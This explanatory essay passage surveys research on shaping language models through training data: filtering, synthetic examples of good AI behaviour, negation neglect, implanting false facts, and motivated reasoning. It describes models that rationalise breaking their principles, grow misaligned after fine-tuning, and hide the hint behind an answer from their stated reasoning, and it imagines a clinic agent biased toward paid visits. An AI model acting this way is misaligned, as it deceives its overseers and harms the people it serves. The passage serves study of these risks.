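A personality test asked how an AI would respond to, for example, someone who wants to destroy a rival's business in revenge. The filtered model picked more manipulative and callous answers than the ordinary one, and its scores were closer to chance. Tice and colleagues think it had a poor idea of how an AI system should behave. They also think it probably didn't know how a deceptive AI could do harm, which would be a serious gap in a model that had to check another AI's work.

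Unlike the clinic's agent, which had information that it had never opened the billing reports, this model had no sign that documents were missing, because the researchers replaced them with repeats of documents they had kept. The filter removed mentions of robots that came with words like "kills" but kept harmless ones. If the model used the remaining text to estimate how often robots in fiction hurt people, its estimate would probably be too low, but nobody asked it for one.

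### Adding well-behaved AIs

The good examples worked better, but the events in them never happened. Other language models wrote them as research papers, news articles, textbook chapters and film summaries. The models were told to describe an AI in a given situation and explain why it chose the good option over the bad one. Some of the texts say their scenario is hypothetical. Others read like reports of real events, such as a paper about an AI code checker that reports a security flaw even though doing so will bring scrutiny on itself.

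These documents are a very biased sample of how AI systems behave in general, because each covered scenario had about 2,800 in which the AI did the right thing. If the clinic's agent learned from them that AIs nearly always behave well, it might trust a supplier's agent too easily. But the same belief is fairly accurate about the trained model itself, which now chooses the good option about nine times out of ten. The experiment can't separate the model's beliefs about AIs in general from its beliefs about itself, because the questions measure what it predicts an AI assistant would do rather than what it thinks of other AIs.

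The documents also describe the tempting option and the reasons to reject it, which is information the filtered model lacks. This may be part of why they work. Knowledge of bad behaviour could make later training more effective, which would explain why the model with extra bad examples ended up better than the ordinary one after assistant training. However, when the bad examples came only near the end of pretraining, the finished assistant was worse than the ordinary one, at about 45%.

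Using openly fictional texts would be more honest, but they helped much less. Tice and colleagues rewrote old novels, such as *Huckleberry Finn*, to include a kind AI companion. These stories were mostly plot and scenery and resembled the test scenarios less, which may explain the weaker effect, so it isn't clear that the good examples need to look like factual reports.

Adding good examples throughout pretraining cut the average capability score from 49% to 45%, while adding them only late cut it to 47%. The examples also didn't protect the model from later goal-altering updates. All four models showed emergent misalignment after fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice.

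### Labelling a claim as false

A developer might prefer to keep a dangerous claim in the training data with a warning attached. The clinic's agent could then read an essay arguing that patients would rather be left alone, under a notice that the claim is false. The agent would learn that people make this claim but would not accept it itself.

In 2026, Harry Mayne, Lev McKinney and colleagues found that models trained on documents that label a claim as false often learn the claim as if it were true, an effect they called negation neglect. They invented six claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. For each claim, they generated documents that treated it as true, then added several sentences before and after the text saying it was fabricated. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large open model, on each claim's documents and asked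 each copy 50 questions about its claim.

| How the model met the claim | Answers that treated it as true |
| --- | --- |
| Not at all | 2.5% |
| Training on documents without warnings | 92.4% |
| Training on documents with warnings | 88.6% |
| Training on documents with warnings and the true story | 39.9% |
| Documents with warnings in the prompt, no training | 15.3% |

Putting a warning before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim made little difference. When the documents described the claim as fiction, or as having a 3% chance of being true, a smaller model's belief in the claim still rose from 12% to more than 97%. An agent that trusted the 3% label and conditionalised on it would have ended up with a credence of about 3%.

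Denials worked when they were part of the sentence, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold". Belief was then 0% for one claim and 7% for another, about an invented person called Brennan Holloway. After reading many times that Holloway was not a dentist, the model denied it when asked, but still tended to write "dentist" when filling in a blank.

The cause is only partly clear. In one experiment, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues trained a model on the documents with warnings, along with 150 questions whose answers denied the claim. The model learned to predict the documents exactly as well as one trained without those answers, but it didn't believe the claim. A model can therefore learn the documents without believing them. But when the researchers removed the answers and continued training, belief rose quickly. Training seems to favour weights that make the model believe the claim, even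 when other weights fit the text equally well.

This is a problem for the protective filter that looked best in theory, which lets the agent take in information without adopting what would change its goals. To use that filter, the agent must store "someone argues that X" without also storing X as true. Models can mostly do this when the text is in the prompt, but they can lose the distinction when trained on it. The clinic could keep the essay and its warning in the agent's written memory, where the agent would read them together. If the developers later trained the agent on that memory, the warning might stop working.

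Retraction notices on scientific papers are a natural concern because they usually appear above otherwise unchanged text. In rough early tests, the same researchers found that some models repeated a retracted paper's conclusions, yet identified the paper as retracted when asked about it directly. They couldn't rule out that the models' training data also included copies from before the retraction.

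The problem extends to behaviour. The researchers trained another model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on conversations in which an assistant behaved badly, each with a warning that the model should not respond this way. It became about as misaligned as a copy trained without the warnings, especially on questions close to the training data. This did not happen with every model they tried.

In inoculation prompting, an added instruction does limit what a model learns, but it mainly stops a narrow behaviour from spreading. The instruction also asks for that behaviour, whereas a warning makes the behaviour more surprising. A short follow-up test fits this explanation of the difference. When the researchers described the claim in the user's message and trained only on the document that followed, the model didn't come to believe the claim at all.

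### Teaching something false

Developers could also counter a dangerous belief by teaching the model a false one. For example, the clinic's developers could train its agent to believe that insurers pay the same for a phone call as for a visit. Even an agent that had started to care about money would then have no reason to book needless visits, but it would misjudge the clinic's income.

Synthetic document fine-tuning can make such a belief last. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) used it to implant 24 false facts in an open model with 70 billion parameters. The trained models relied on the plausible ones when writing code or making rough estimates, and defended them in debate. Beliefs that contradicted basic knowledge were more brittle. A model trained to believe that gravity weakens with the cube of distance used this rule in physics problems, but called it false when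 asked to find mistakes in a text. Putting a false fact in the prompt also affected the model's work, but the model abandoned the belief under pressure.

A developer might still prefer the prompt, because a false fact there is easy to withdraw. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an attempt to combine the two methods by training a model on documents about many false facts. Each document began with a tag containing its fact, so that the model would learn to believe whatever the tag contained. This worked nearly as well as training a separate model for each fact on some tests, but fell short on others.

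A false belief may also damage beliefs about other things. One small experiment tested this on Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. The experimenter measured how well each model's internal activity separated true statements from false ones, using a probe, a simple formula that reads a probability from the activity a:

P(true) = σ(w · a), where w = μ_T − μ_F.

Here μ_T is the average activity on true statements, μ_F the average on false ones, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The table shows the gap between the average probability for plainly true statements, such as "The Great Wall of China is in China", and the average for plainly false ones. A perfect gap would be 1.

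| Fine-tuning text | Gap, 3 billion | Gap, 8 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| False: cake batter needs frozen butter | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| False: astronomers found a new dwarf planet in 2024 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| False: the answers to sums depend on where you are | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Conversations about air travel | not tested | 0.88 |
| Ordinary assistant conversations | not tested | 0.89 |
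| Worked maths problems | not tested | 0.75 |

All three false claims narrowed the gap, and the neutral conversations didn't. But the worked maths problems narrowed it about as much as the false claims, so unfamiliar material may have caused some of the damage. The smaller of the two models gave higher probabilities to false statements, while the larger one mostly gave lower probabilities to true ones. The experiment used only 40 test statements, so its results are suggestive at best.

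Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, made a better comparison by matching each model trained on false documents with one trained on similar truthful documents. They tested eight models on questions about capital cities and on a game in which a program turned the models' answers into a choice of card. After training on false documents, the models gave the false answer to at least 95.8% of direct questions, but in the game they chose the card matching that answer only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than the truthfully trained models did. Their accuracy in the game fell by more than those choices could explain, so the training probably did damage beyond teaching the false answers.

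A model's existing knowledge gives it limited protection against false training text. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued the pretraining of several models on text that included false versions of well-known facts, such as the capital of France. The models switched to the false answer 21% to 28% of the time when 10% of the text was false, and 79% to 91% of the time when 90% or more was false. Larger models weren't consistently more resistant.

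### False lessons that change values

Training a model on claims it disbelieves can also make it behave badly in general. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on harmless but wrong answers to questions about maths, trivia, cooking and sports. The answers ranged from slightly wrong to nonsensical. The model gave misaligned answers to 4% of unrelated questions after training on the mildest maths errors, and to more than 60% after training on the worst. It now gave wrong answers when answering in its own words, but when it had to choose between a right and a wrong answer, it still assigned a higher probability to the right one.

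Nonsensical answers differ from slightly wrong ones in many ways, so the researchers also tried single facts from the news. They picked 12 on which the original model strongly favoured the truth, and created two sets of texts asserting the same false version of each. One set came from a model under instructions to assert the claim and never admit that it was false. The other came from a model that had a detailed description of a world where the claim was true. After fine-tuning, a probe measured how much belief in the truth survived:

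surviving belief = (average score of the true version − average score of the false version) / spread of scores on unrelated text.

A value well above zero means the model still represents the truth as true, and a value below zero means the false version has replaced it. Among models trained on the first set, those that kept more of their belief in the truth were more misaligned, with a correlation of 0.96 across facts. The coherent story usually changed the model's belief, and it caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts.

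So the clinic's developers would run a risk whether or not the agent believed their lesson. If it came to believe that insurers pay the same for calls and visits, it would misjudge the accounts. If it only learned to say so, its behaviour might get worse everywhere. Screening the texts in advance wouldn't help much. A standard safety classifier flagged at most 2.2% of any false set, and the internal measures the researchers tried responded to falsehood but didn't predict which set would do more harm.

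The researchers attribute the harm to the conflict between what a model asserts and what it still believes. Their evidence is a correlation, and the two sets of texts also differed in wording. The coherent stories did less harm even when the model's earlier belief survived to the same degree, so something else must matter too. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues warn that true news might have the same effect if it contradicts what a model already believes, because the model can't tell such news from a falsehood. That would be a serious problem for continual learning, but they didn't test it, since their true texts stated only what the model already favoured.

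### Bending the rules to fit

Developers sometimes find that training has given a model an unwanted tendency and add an instruction against it. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, studied how a model reasons when its instructions and its training conflict. They trained Llama 3 8B to write out its reasoning before answering, and gave it one of five tendencies: complying with harmful requests, preferring risky options, preferring safe ones, wanting rewards now, or waiting for larger ones.

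In each of ten rounds, the model wrote 16 responses to every training prompt. Howe and Carroll scored how well each response fitted the intended tendency, and trained the model to prefer the best response to the worst. They also penalised badly formatted output, but didn't reward any particular way of reasoning. Then they tested the model on new prompts with a "constitution", a list of principles that opposed the tendency. For example, a model trained to take rewards immediately had to consider which option created the most value in the long run.

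As training went on, the models followed the constitution less. In their reasoning, they increasingly reinterpreted its principles to support what they had learned to do, or played down the harm, but they rarely just ignored it. One model argued that writing a racist essay would benefit society by making people angry enough to fight racism. Another chose an immediate reward despite the principle about long-term value, because it said it might not need the money in a year.

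To measure this, Howe and Carroll had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, score the reasoning from 1 (genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). One of them also scored 50 examples by hand. The two scores matched exactly in 27 examples and were within one point in 46. When the scores were grouped into "genuine" (1 or 2) and "motivated" (3 to 5), Cohen's kappa was 0.80. A kappa of 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is perfect agreement.

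This check supports the judge, but all 50 examples came from one round of one setting. The judge could also see the constitution, and its scores closely tracked disobedience, so it may partly have been penalising models for wrong answers. The test prompts in four of the five settings also asked the model to say what it thought was right before working through the principles, which invites rationalisation. With a stricter prompt, the models obeyed more often, but motivated reasoning still increased over training in most settings. Howe and Carroll used one small model and ran each experiment once.

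In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) looked for signs of motivated reasoning in a model's internal activity. They gave three open models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours option A. They counted a case as motivated if the model switched to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint in its reasoning. They then trained a probe to predict these cases from the model's internal activity before it wrote any reasoning. Given a motivated case and another case, the probe ranked the motivated one higher 65% to 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

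Another probe predicted which answer the hint had favoured. In one model, it was right 99% of the time at the start of the reasoning, not much better than chance in the middle, and right 95% of the time near the end. The model seems to return to the hint as it reaches an answer. But a successful probe doesn't prove that the activity it reads causes the answer. Following an expert's hint can also be sensible, in which case the fault is leaving the hint out of the explanation.

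### How close is this to self-deception?

Like people with directional goals in Kunda's account, the models in Howe and Carroll's experiment built a case for their conclusion, arguing that the rules allowed what they did. But the prompt told the models to go through the principles, so they had to write something about each one, while people often build their case without being asked.

It is also unclear whether the models wanted anything. Training had made certain answers more likely, and that alone could have produced the same text. The models that followed hints were even less likely to have wanted a particular conclusion, since nothing suggests they cared whether the answer was A or B.

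Self-deception requires a belief that goes against one's evidence, but Howe and Carroll studied models' reasoning and choices, not what the models believed afterwards. A model that twists a rule to justify taking money now may still estimate the value of waiting correctly when it has nothing to justify. Experimenters could test this by asking it for that estimate in a separate conversation, without a constitution or a choice to defend.

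The models that asserted false answers while still favouring the truth are closer to someone reciting a false line under orders than to someone deceiving themselves, even though they seem to hold contradictory beliefs, as in the static puzzle about self-deception. When a model fully accepts a coherent false story, its trainers have deceived it, so that isn't self-deception either.

An agent with a memory could come closer to self-deception. Suppose the clinic's agent has learned to favour visits that pay, and argues that a patient who needs only a phone call would benefit from being seen. If it saves the note "patients like this do better with a visit", it may later treat the note as evidence and become more confident each time it reads it. Its own biased reasoning would then have led it to a false belief, and the original test results, which support the opposite conclusion, might still be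 on file.
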